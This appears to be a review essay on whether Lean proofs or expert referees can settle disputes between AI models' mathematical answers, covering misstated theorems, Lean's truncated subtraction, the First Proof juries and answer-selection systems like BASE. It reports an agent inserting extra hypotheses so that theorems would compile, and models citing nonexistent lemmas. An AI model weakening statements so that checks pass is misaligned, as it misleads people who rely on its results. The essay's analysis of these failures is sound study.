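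The harder version removes the beginning of each list and asks whether only finitely many numbers become impossible. Without the three 1s, the entries below x may add up to less than x − 1, so the argument fails. The harder version also requires that the bases have no common factor. If they were all even, every sum would be even, and every odd number would be impossible.

Erdős had stated the problem in three papers. The one he wrote with Burr, Graham and Li contains the harder version. In the other two he left out a key condition, and the website and the Lean statement used the easier version. Bloom wrote that he would normally be suspicious of such a short proof, but that he could see no mistake and it was in Lean, "so clearly it just works". He was right that the proof worked, but he also pointed out that the problem in the joint paper is harder. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved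 "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

If two models had been asked that month whether anyone had solved problem 124, one could have answered yes and the other no, each supported by a paper by Erdős. The kernel had worked correctly, and the translation was faithful to the text on the website. Bloom planned to keep the problem open, add the missing condition to its main statement, and record the easier version as solved. He was deciding which question mattered, and Lean had no bearing on that. The proof did help reveal how different the two versions were, which apparently nobody had noticed until Aristotle solved one of them.

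### Hypotheses that an agent added

When the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof, it can make its task easier by changing the statement. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* is a student's account of this from a programming languages group at the University of Washington. The student had submitted a paper on how computers round numbers, and then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to formalize its definitions and eight theorems. The work went smoothly until the student noticed that the agent had put extra hypotheses into some of the theorems. Schematically, with H for the paper's hypotheses and C for the conclusion:

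```
theorem intended  (h : H) : C
theorem submitted (h : H) (extra : E) : C
```

The submitted theorem says that C holds when both H and E do. Unless E follows from H, it is too weak.

The student told the agent to remove the additions. It tried to derive them from the paper's own hypotheses, gave up, and then found a counterexample. The counterexample arose from the definition of "rounding to odd", a rule that picks whichever neighboring number has an odd last digit. The paper had left some corner cases open, and the agent had filled them in wrongly. After the student repaired the definition and excluded one number format, the agent found another counterexample for formats that keep only one significant digit. In binary that digit is always 1 for a nonzero number, so presumably every neighbor counts as odd and the rule can't choose. The theorem did need an extra hypothesis, though a weaker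 one than the agent had first inserted. The agent proved the last of the eight theorems after nearly two workdays.

So the theorem was false as the paper stated it, but Lean would accept the agent's version. If a referee had claimed a counterexample and a coauthor had answered with the compiled file, the file would have counted in the coauthor's favor, even though the coauthor was wrong. The added hypothesis was a clue to the error, since it covered the place where the paper's argument failed, but only someone who compared the formal theorem with the paper would have noticed the clue. UW PLSE concludes that the user needs enough expertise to tell whether the agent's definitions and statements are right.

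Comparator guards against this kind of change only if a trusted person, rather than the agent, supplies the statement. In a December 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute says Elliot Glazer wants a standalone file for every open problem in two public collections, so that anyone who receives a supposed solution can reply "your code changed the theorem statement". Rute suspects the files would mainly help with cranks. They might also help with agents.

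Sometimes the code leaves out the disputed claim altogether. Buzzard writes on Xena that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra from 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily conclude, wrongly, that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture.

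### Goldbach's conjecture with the wrong subtraction

Tao, Alexeev and the student came across these problems by accident, but Karazoupis (2026) deliberately introduced one in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. In Karazoupis's version, the intended claim is that for every even n ≥ 6 there are odd primes p and q with p + q = n.

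The misleading version replaces the equation p + q = n with p + q − n = 0. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so a subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0 instead. For example, 6 − 20 is 0. The condition therefore requires only that p + q be at most n. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even n from 6 upward, and the proof uses them every time.

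Karazoupis submitted this to an online version of comparator. The file used ordinary arithmetic and Lean's usual definition of a prime, with no added axioms or `sorry`, and it passed all six kernel checks. A separate calculation over 999,998 even numbers showed that 3 + 3 equals only one of them, 6.

All six kernels correctly checked the same misleading statement. Extra kernels help when one of them might wrongly accept a proof, but they would not have helped here. The result is not evidence for either side in a dispute about Goldbach's conjecture.

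Karazoupis planted the error, so the experiment shows that such an error can pass every check, but not how often this happens. The error is also easy to find in a one-line statement if the reader knows how Lean subtracts. Karazoupis's larger worry is that the same flaw could go unnoticed in millions of lines of AI-written proof. Yet Karazoupis grants that if someone has independently established that the final statement and its definitions are faithful, no amount of surrounding code can make an invalid step valid. The reader therefore has to examine only the statement and whatever it depends on.

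### A definition with nothing to define

Tao's exponent and the misleading Goldbach statement both result from the way Lean's functions always return a value of the expected type, even where ordinary mathematics would give a fraction, a negative number or no value. Bastounis and colleagues start from another example of this behavior and reach a much more general conclusion.

They first distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization. In the first, a faithful formal statement already exists, and an AI system has to turn an informal proof into a Lean proof of it. Any proof that Lean accepts counts as success. In the second, the AI system has to translate a whole text, including its definitions, theorems and proofs, without changing its meaning.

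As the polynomial example showed, the easier task lets an AI system replace the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues report that ChatGPT-6 replaced even a correct proof about symmetric matrices, and they object at length that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes formalization also replaces the original argument. But they accept that a Lean proof of a faithful statement shows that the theorem is true, which is all that most disputes between models require. They and the people who would let the checker decide disagree about how anyone obtains a faithful statement.

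Their example is an imaginary textbook. Its author makes a numbered list of polynomials p(n, x₁, …, x_k) with whole-number coefficients and picks one. The author then defines m as the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k, sets r = 1/(m + 1), and remarks that obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r may not exist. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation is x₁ + x₂ = n, which always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. Since no n lacks a solution, m and r don't exist. Bastounis and colleagues show a Lean translation that compiles anyway. It defines m with `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. So m becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

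A checked proof could decide a dispute wrongly. Suppose two models are asked for the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and one answers "0" while the other answers "there is no such number". The second model is right, because the set of such numbers is empty. But if the template reads "`sInf` of this set equals ___", Lean proves that the answer is 0, because `sInf` of the empty set of natural numbers is defined as 0. The correct answer can't be entered, since the blank accepts only a number.

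### Problems that no program can solve

A translator can avoid this mistake every time only if it can determine whether m exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always determine this, and they use a hierarchy of unsolvable problems to measure how unsolvable the problem is.

The lowest level of the hierarchy contains questions that a program can always answer, such as whether 91 is prime. The next level contains questions that ask whether there is a number with some property that a program can check. A program can try 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it will eventually find such a number if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and the program can never safely answer no. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is at this level. So is the question of whether a polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers, which is a version of Hilbert's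 tenth problem.

Whether m exists is a question one level higher still, because it depends on whether there is an n for which no choice of x₁, …, x_k solves the equation. With a device that instantly answered any question of the halting kind, you could check whether the equation has a solution when n is 0, then when n is 1, and so on. This search ends if some n has no solution but goes on forever if every n has one, so you would face the same difficulty as before. By the theorem, once there are at least nine unknowns besides n, no program equipped with such a device can always determine whether m exists.

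Adding more layers of "there is" and "for every" to the definition of m in the same construction gives a textbook example at each higher level. Bastounis and colleagues index these levels by the number of limits a method needs. With one limit, the method may revise its answer but eventually stops doing so. For the halting problem, you can answer "no" until the program stops and then switch to "yes". The final answer is always right, although someone looking at a "no" can't tell whether it is final. The question about m takes two limits, one inside the other, and the later examples take three, four and so on. A translator that handled all of them would need more than any finite number. This is precisely what they mean by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem".

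### What the theorem means for an ordinary question

The theorem rules out a single method that works on every input, but it doesn't make any particular input hard. For x₁ + x₂ − n, a one-line argument shows that m doesn't exist. Similarly, no program can solve the halting problem, but programmers show every day that particular programs stop. A dispute between two models concerns one question, so the people involved need only answer that one correctly.

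The theorem gives no more reason to distrust translation by AI than translation by experts, because mathematicians also have no method that settles every case of the textbook example.

It also applies only to a translator that must always respond, either with a faithful translation or with a verdict that none is possible. Bastounis and colleagues say that an AI system will have to admit that it can't resolve many cases. A system that sometimes answers "I don't know whether this number exists" could be entirely trustworthy, and that answer would be useful to someone trying to settle a dispute.

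The translator could also avoid the problem in this example by writing "there is a least such n, and the identity holds for r = 1/(n + 1)", which requires no knowledge of whether such an n exists. If none does, the statement is false and no sound kernel will accept a proof of it. This moves the unsolvable part from the translator to the prover, where everyone already expected unsolvable problems. Bastounis and colleagues could object that the textbook's author assumed m exists but never asserted it, so the new statement changes the meaning. Philosophers have argued about sentences like this since 1905, when Bertrand Russell proposed reading "the king of France is bald" as partly a claim that there is a king of France. But the explicit version seems better for settling a dispute, because both sides can see what they are being asked to accept.

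The paper's practical evidence is more worrying than its theorem and has little to do with unsolvability. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues blame the method of guessing translations until Lean accepts one, which they think is bound to fail because no AI system can always tell when to refrain from translating. But Lean users found these errors by reading the code, and a competent translator could have formalized the statements correctly.

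People also often resolve ambiguities without a general method. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom did this for his website and for Epoch AI's benchmark. He can be wrong, and problem 124 shows that even a carefully kept list can contain the easier reading of a question. But when someone noticed, he could compare the papers and change the statement.

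### Statements too long to read

All of this assumes that a person can read the formal statement. Buzzard writes on Xena that experts usually, but not always, find it easy to tell whether a formal statement matches the informal one. The exceptions arise when Mathlib lacks the definitions needed and someone has to supply them. One proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code, and that doesn't include any attempt at a proof.

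The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The list includes infinite families and a number of exceptions, the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet define. The formal statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code, in a file that imports over 250,000 lines. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard thinks the fact that Axiom's system managed to prove the formal statement is by far the strongest evidence that it matches the intended theorem.

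A checked proof is good evidence that the formal statement is not too strong, but no evidence about whether it is too weak. If the code for one sporadic group accidentally described some other group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. If a definition accidentally let in groups that don't belong, the list would be longer and the theorem easier to prove. Someone has to read the definitions to rule that out, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups.

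## The case for keeping expert readers as judges

Only someone who knows finite group theory can check the definitions of the sporadic groups. Some mathematicians would let such experts decide the dispute as well as check the wording of the formal statement. A kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, but an expert who reads two conflicting answers can ask the person who posed the question what they meant. The expert may also notice that the question makes no sense as written, or find the step where the losing argument fails and judge whether anyone could repair it.

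Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, lists five things that journals expect a mathematics referee to judge: whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters, whether other people can follow it, and, indirectly, who gets the credit. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who wants Lean to take over the checking of correctness, concedes that it does only the first job completely and part of the second. Only those two jobs matter much in a dispute about whether a theorem is true, but Tao's exponent and Erdős problem 124 both went wrong on the second, whether the argument proves what is claimed.

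### Friedman's objection

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, makes a more philosophical argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He was troubled that people treated the problems in OpenAI's 722 papers as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians could examine them.

Friedman starts from Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. That standard is too strict for most of life, but mathematicians can often meet it because their objects are abstract. Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Trying and failing to picture a line that meets the circle three times convinces you that the claim is true. It also gives you a better picture of lines and circles, which you would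 not get by taking someone's word for the claim.

Friedman thinks Lean mechanizes this kind of skepticism, and he believes the results it verifies. But he calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority", because he doesn't know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Someone who learns only that Lean accepted the answer 4 knows which model to believe, but not why the other one answered 3.

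Friedman is right that most people who accept a Lean verdict take it on trust, but trusting an expert is also an appeal to authority. By his standard, only the jurors gain knowledge from a jury's verdict, so his argument supports reading the proof yourself more than letting an expert decide.

### Understanding as the goal

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI models can now solve major open problems, but object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They say mathematicians normally absorb a solution through years of talks, discussions and simplifications that ideally end in a textbook. They fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the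 conditions in which new ideas develop.

The declaration matters here because a Lean verdict is a true/false statement of this kind, although the declaration doesn't mention proof assistants or propose that experts settle disputes. If a million-line proof shows which of two models was right about a conjecture, mathematicians may still not know why the answer is correct. An expert who works out why one of the solutions fails has usually learned something that other people can use.

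The declaration drew more than 7,000 signatures within a week, and some criticism. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that formally verified machine proofs give them more theorems to use. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU in Munich, agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics, but notes that universities and journals have long rewarded people for output. Nguyen's reply seems right for settling disputes. Someone who needs a lemma today can rely on the proof assistant's verdict before understanding the proof, as long as somebody eventually works to understand it.

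### The First Proof juries

The most careful trial of expert judging is First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions they haven't published. In the informal first round, in February 2026, anyone could try the ten problems for a week, and the organizers didn't grade the answers. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, OpenAI's model seemed to get five right and Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia six, although experts disagreed about one of the six.

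Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who wasn't involved, said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models would overstate a known result they were citing, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, said they had learned from the round how difficult it can be to check the answers.

For the second round, the organizers recruited a jury of 30 referees, an approach that Epoch AI later decided against for its own benchmark. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), four AI systems had 24 hours to answer ten problems without human help. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names, and the referees met at Harvard for two days in June to read the solutions. They could rate a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major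 revisions, or reject it. If a solution contained a gap, the referee had to decide whether a competent mathematician could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. If so, the revision was minor and the solution passed.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed six, as Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. ProofCouncil uses several chatbots that check and improve one another's answers.

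On one problem, the systems gave conflicting answers that no single verdict could have resolved. In the problem, you have non-negative weights that add up to 1 and keep each one independently with probability p, so the kept weights total p on average. The problem asks for which values of p the kept total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. Some values clearly fail, such as p = 0.4. With three equal weights, you would need to keep at least two to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is only 0.352.

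One system conjectured that the only values of p that work are 0 and the fractions 1/k. Two others claimed to prove that every p from 0 to 1/3 works. ProofCouncil proved a more modest result, that 1/k works for every k and 2/k works when k is at least 6. The value 2/7 therefore works, which refutes the conjecture.

The referees rejected the two sweeping proofs because both proofs relied on lemmas that don't appear in the cited papers. For one proof, the referees also constructed a counterexample to a lemma. The range from 0 to 1/3 may well be correct, though. The mathematicians who set the problem suspect that proving it could be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years, and their own proof covers only values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil passed with an incomplete answer. Lean could have checked its theorems, but only someone who knew the field could judge that such a partial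 answer was good enough to pass, or that the two rejected answers might still be true.

The referees could also explain what had gone wrong. On a geometry problem, one system cited a theorem that doesn't appear in the paper it named, an earlier one by the mathematician who set the problem. The theorem was essentially the problem itself, so the system could derive the answer from it in a few lines. Another system began with two inequalities that a referee refuted by rescaling the shapes. Multiplying every length by c multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵, so the inequalities can't hold at every scale.

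The referees didn't always agree. On a problem about matroids, an abstract version of linear independence, they debated whether one solution needed major revisions or should be rejected. The solution relied on a "fact" that the cited literature doesn't contain. The referees spent a long time on it and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. The editors rejected the solution.

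By October the systems had improved. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes a third round with five entrants and another jury of about 30, who scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten problems correctly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven, and a system built on a freely downloadable model answered none. The other two systems scored four and three, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The organizers had introduced negative scores to discourage wrong answers, and the system that scored three declined to answer half of the problems.

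GPT-6 Astra's answers to all ten problems cost $36. Thirty experts met in Pittsburgh for two days to grade them and the other entries.

### Right answers to the wrong question

A study of the Erdős problems gives a better idea of how often a correct proof answers the wrong question. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia's AI verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians then reached a definite verdict on 200 of them, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Of those 63, only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 were correct only under a reading he hadn't intended, which often made the problem trivial.

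If someone had translated the same readings into Lean, its kernel should in principle have accepted proofs of all 63 answers, but almost four in five of those proofs would have answered the wrong question. Most of the misreadings came from notation and definitions. For instance, "convolution" can mean combining terms whose positions add up to n or terms whose positions multiply to n, and Aletheia hadn't seen the website's conventions. Supplying those conventions would presumably have prevented many of the errors, but it wouldn't have helped with problem 75, which the website had copied accurately from a paper in which Erdős misstated it. Outside experts noticed the mistake only after Aletheia had solved the flawed version.

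The same study shows where expert judgment becomes unreliable. Most of the team were not specialists in the relevant areas, so they first cut the candidates to 27 with quick judgments that may have been noisy. Four of the five mathematicians who graded a solution to problem 1051 accepted it. The fifth objected to a deduction that Aletheia had justified only by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". They could not agree after discussing it, and used a solution from another run. A Lean proof of the deduction would have shown whether it was true, but not whether Aletheia had justified it adequately.

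### A counterexample that anyone can check

Some disputes can be settled without a jury or Lean. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move points using polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the map scales volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it.

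The two-dimensional version of the Jacobian conjecture dates from 1884, and the general one from 1939. Several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed proofs that contained subtle errors. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Fable 5. The counterexample fits into a single post on X (Monash Lens, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*).

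A reader can check the three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in two steps. The first is to calculate the map's nine partial derivatives and combine them into the determinant, where everything cancels except the number −2. The second is to evaluate the map at two different points that it sends to the same place. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two. Adding more coordinates and leaving them unchanged gives counterexamples in higher dimensions. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

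If one model had defended the conjecture and another had produced this formula, a student with a computer algebra program could have settled the dispute in minutes. But such a check works only when one side can produce something easy to test.

### Too much for experts to read

In November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, that no jury could have read. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function and has consequences for how the primes are distributed. Fukui recounts that Alpöge published a four-page note and more than 17 million lines of Lean, and explained that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. Within about a day, other people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines, several independent checkers had accepted it, and two organizations behind Lean and Mathlib had certified both the statement and the proof.

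Experts had written and checked Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis years earlier. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg had noticed that an early version depended on the value Lean assigns to the zeta function at 1, where the function is undefined. If that value had been 0, the stated hypothesis would have been trivially false. The value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point 1.

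Even ordinary submissions can overwhelm the available readers. If all 30 referees worked on both days of First Proof's second round, they spent about a day and a half of expert time on each solution. The Ramanujan Challenge, a contest on formulas for constants such as π, received 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of written proofs. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that there was time and money for only one human evaluator for each part of a submission, and that Lean code was easier and quicker to judge than prose. Buzzard responds more drastically to the same shortage of readers, by refusing to read informal AI proofs at all.

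AI graders can't yet replace expert readers. Sorani and colleagues had three models grade the written proofs as correct, partial or seriously flawed, and the models agreed with the human evaluator 66.2% of the time. When the models also received AI-written summaries and the results of automatic tests, they wrongly passed fewer proofs but rejected more correct ones, and agreement fell to 63.3%. The human verdicts may contain errors too, since nobody graded the proofs a second time.

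Experts with plenty of time can still fail to reach certainty. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture worked on it for years and, by one report, ended up "99% certain". Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory, passed peer review and appeared in 2021 in a journal of which he is chief editor, though he took no part in the decision. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had already reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair, and most mathematicians haven't accepted the proof. Machine-written proofs may be even harder to read. One First Proof referee rated a solution essentially flawless technically, but complained that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

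*Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends the obvious compromise, in which a person checks the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system checks the long, mechanical part. Experts stay in charge of the question, where the Erdős study found them most useful.

Fukui had submitted a proof that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the error, because claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a hidden one and few number theorists would agree to search for it. The reviewer suggested using AI agents to formalize the argument in Lean instead. After months of work, Fukui had verified everything in Lean except the last general step. Fukui had shown that certain polynomials are not squares and wrongly concluded that their values could never be squares. That inference fails for t² + 1, which is not the square of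 a polynomial but equals 1, a square number, at t = 0. The reviewer had been right to doubt the paper but couldn't have told Fukui where it failed.

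## Choosing among competing answers with Lean: methods and results

Fukui needed months to formalize one argument, but many disagreements between models concern questions with short answers. For these, a computer can formalize the question, search for proofs and pick an answer without human help. Several research groups have built systems that do this and tested them on school and competition problems with known answers. They usually compare the results with a majority vote over the same candidate answers. Using a proof assistant has mostly been more accurate than voting, but the gain tends to be small unless the model supplying the answers is weak.

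### The first systems

*Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind that used Isabelle. Google's language model Minerva wrote 64 solutions to each problem. For each solution, a language model translated the question and the solution's answer into Isabelle, then turned the solution into an outline of a formal proof, which Isabelle's automated tools tried to fill in. The system made ten such attempts per solution and counted the solution as verified if any succeeded. It then took a majority vote among the verified solutions, or among all 64 if none were verified.

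Suppose the problem is to find the positive roots of x² − 4 = 0, and some solutions give 2 while others give ±2. The formal statement for ±2 is that x is a positive root exactly when x is 2 or −2. Isabelle can't prove this, because −2 isn't positive, so the votes for ±2 don't count. But if the translation leaves out "positive", ±2 becomes provable. Zhou and colleagues therefore added two filters. One replaces the conclusion of the statement with `False` and discards the statement if Isabelle can still prove it, since its assumptions must then contradict each other. The other has the language model judge whether the translation is faithful.

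Across five sets of problems, majority voting was right 61.5% of the time on average, and the system with Isabelle was right 65.0% of the time. When GPT-3.5 replaced Minerva as the translator of the statements, the average rose to 68.2%, so a better translator added almost as much as Isabelle had. With this translator, the largest gains over voting were on number theory problems, from 23.7% to 36.1%, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 67.2% to 79.4%. In one problem that the vote got wrong, a herd of camels and dromedaries has 180 heads and 304 humps. The problem translates into two short equations, from which Isabelle can prove that there are 56 dromedaries.

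The gain depended heavily on how good the original solutions were. Isabelle raised accuracy on GSM8K from 27.7% to 48.4% with the smallest version of Minerva, but only from 75.6% to 78.8% with the largest. A strong model's most common answer is usually right already, so the proof assistant has little to correct.

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *FANS*, applied the idea in Lean. Their system also votes among the answers that have an accepted proof, but it returns to an ordinary vote if the winner has too few votes, to guard against mistranslation. With answers from the small model Mistral-7B, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, rose from 33.8% to 36.4%. On a set of 40 harder contest problems, it rose from five correct answers (12.5%) to six (15.0%), which Yao and colleagues list as a 20% improvement.

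They also tried having a model check the translations. When each solver checked its own, average accuracy over four benchmarks fell below that of the original method for three of the four solvers. With a larger outside model as the checker, the average rose for all four, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. They then used the known answers to remove every case in which Lean had accepted a proof of a wrong answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average was 34.5% without Lean, 36.1% with the outside checker, and 38.6% with these cases removed. Mistranslation had therefore prevented more than half of the possible gain, even with the outside checker.

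### Translating one answer and editing in the rest

FANS translates the whole question again for every candidate answer. This takes a lot of computing time, and each translation can fail in its own way. Feng and Shi call their alternative BASE. It works as follows:

1. A solver lists eight different answers to the question, with the one it is most confident in first.
2. A translation model writes a formal statement for the first answer. If the statement doesn't type-check, the model tries the second answer, and so on. The first statement that type-checks becomes the base.
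3. A program looks for the base answer in the theorem, ignoring comments, and puts each of the other answers in its place.
4. If the answer doesn't appear there word for word, a model named LeanScribe finds the part of the statement that expresses it. LeanScribe also writes a short Python function that converts the other answers to the same form.
5. Lean type-checks the edited statements, and BASE returns the highest-ranked answer whose statement passes. If none passes, it returns the solver's first choice.

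One test problem asks for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), which is 3√13. The base statement contains this answer as `3 * Real.sqrt 13`, so searching it for the solver's original text would fail. LeanScribe's function extracts the two numbers from an answer and puts them into Lean's notation, so a rival answer of 2√13 becomes `2 * Real.sqrt 13`. The same function works for the other answers, so LeanScribe needs to run only once per problem.

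Translating eight candidates separately takes eight calls to the translation model per problem. BASE averaged between 1.2 and 1.7 calls, depending on the solver and the benchmark, or about 5.4 times fewer overall. The reduction should grow with the number of candidates.

Feng and Shi compared BASE with a system that translates all eight answers separately but otherwise follows the same rule. They used three solvers and four benchmarks, including two American high-school contests, the AMC and AIME. Each table entry gives the percentage accuracy with separate translation, then with BASE.

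| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 70.2 → 79.4 | 45.7 → 51.2 | 58.7 → 67.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.7 → 53.4 | 31.6 → 39.7 | 42.8 → 53.2 |
| AMC | 73.5 → 86.7 | 37.8 → 46.8 | 67.5 → 85.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 → 63.3 | 20.0 → 20.7 | 44.8 → 60.7 |

BASE did better in all twelve comparisons. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain of 23.3 points there is seven problems.

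In all of these results, Lean only type-checked the statements, without checking any proofs, and a wrong answer normally passes that check as easily as a right one. Feng and Shi acknowledge this but argue that type-checking still helps, because an answer of the wrong kind, such as an interval where the question calls for a number, is more likely to produce a statement that Lean rejects.

The selection rule suggests a simpler explanation for the gains. Both systems return the solver's first choice if its statement type-checks straight away, so they can differ only when that translation fails. Separate translation then drops the answer because of the translation model's mistake, whereas BASE can often recover it by inserting it into the statement for another answer. On MATH-500, Gemini 3 Pro's list included the right answer for about 80% of the problems. Separate translation chose it in 87.3%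 of those cases, and BASE in 98.5%.

BASE throws away fewer good answers, but the results give little evidence that Lean recognized bad ones. Feng and Shi's tables leave out the obvious comparison with accepting the solver's first choice without Lean, which might do about as well. If two models disagreed and someone listed their answers in arbitrary order, the rule would usually pick whichever came first.

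### Requiring a proof

Feng and Shi report separate results for when they required a proof. They used DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover with 7 billion parameters, and gave it one attempt at each statement. Accuracy was only 3.6% to 31.4%, mainly because the prover often failed to find a proof. BASE still did better than separate translation in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

The prover completed a proof for 31.4% of the right answers on MATH-500 and 14.5% on the AMC. It also proved about 7% of the wrong answers on average, ranging from 1% to 14% across solvers and benchmarks, because the formal statement did not match the original question. Another small prover, from the Kimina family, proved 29.1% of the right answers on MATH-500 and 8.4% on the AMC.

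Feng and Shi counted a proof only if it contained no `sorry`. On MATH-500, Lean compiled proofs for 15.1% of all candidates, but only 7.3% of candidates had a complete one. A user who accepted every proof that compiled would have relied on an unfinished proof about half the time.

They also put BASE's translation step into a version of FANS, in which accepted proofs and votes decide the answer. This saved computing time by cutting the number of calls to the translation model by a factor of 4.5 to 5.8. Accuracy barely changed, going from 88.2% to 88.6% on MATH-500 and from 62.7% to 61.4% on the AMC, and staying at 13.3% on the AIME. This fits the explanation above, since the large gains disappeared once type-checking no longer decided the answer.

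### One proof attempt for all the candidates

BASE reduces the translation work, but a prover still has to work on each answer separately. Lin and colleagues trained a prover to handle all the answers in one call. It receives the template and the list of candidate answers, then writes a single proof and lists the values for which it predicts the proof will work. Lean then tries the proof with each listed value in the answer slot. The same proof can work for several values because Lean commands can carry out routine steps, such as arithmetic, for whatever number is in the statement.

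The training started from two existing provers, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. About 5,000 examples taught each prover the new format. Reinforcement learning followed, with these rewards:

- 0 if the output has the wrong format, changes the template or contains a forbidden shortcut such as `sorry`
- 0.1 if the output is valid but Lean accepts the proof for none of the listed values
- 1 if Lean accepts it for one value
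- 2 if Lean accepts it for two or more different values

Lin and colleagues give the highest reward for such pairs, even when a question has only one answer, because the pairs expose unfaithful statements. The prover therefore gets the most reward on faulty templates, but it gains nothing by introducing a fault, because an output that changes the template gets no reward.

When all the candidates are whole numbers or finite decimals, the prover may also propose its own answer. The restriction to these numbers stops it from repeating the question as the answer. Letting the prover propose answers could help when both models in a dispute are wrong. Lin and colleagues tested the smaller prover on statements for which every candidate was wrong. When the prover had to choose from the list, Lean accepted answers for 6.6% of the statements, all necessarily wrong. When the prover could also propose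 its own, Lean accepted answers for 22.3%. With no candidates at all, the figure was 26.1%, so a list of wrong answers seems to mislead the prover.

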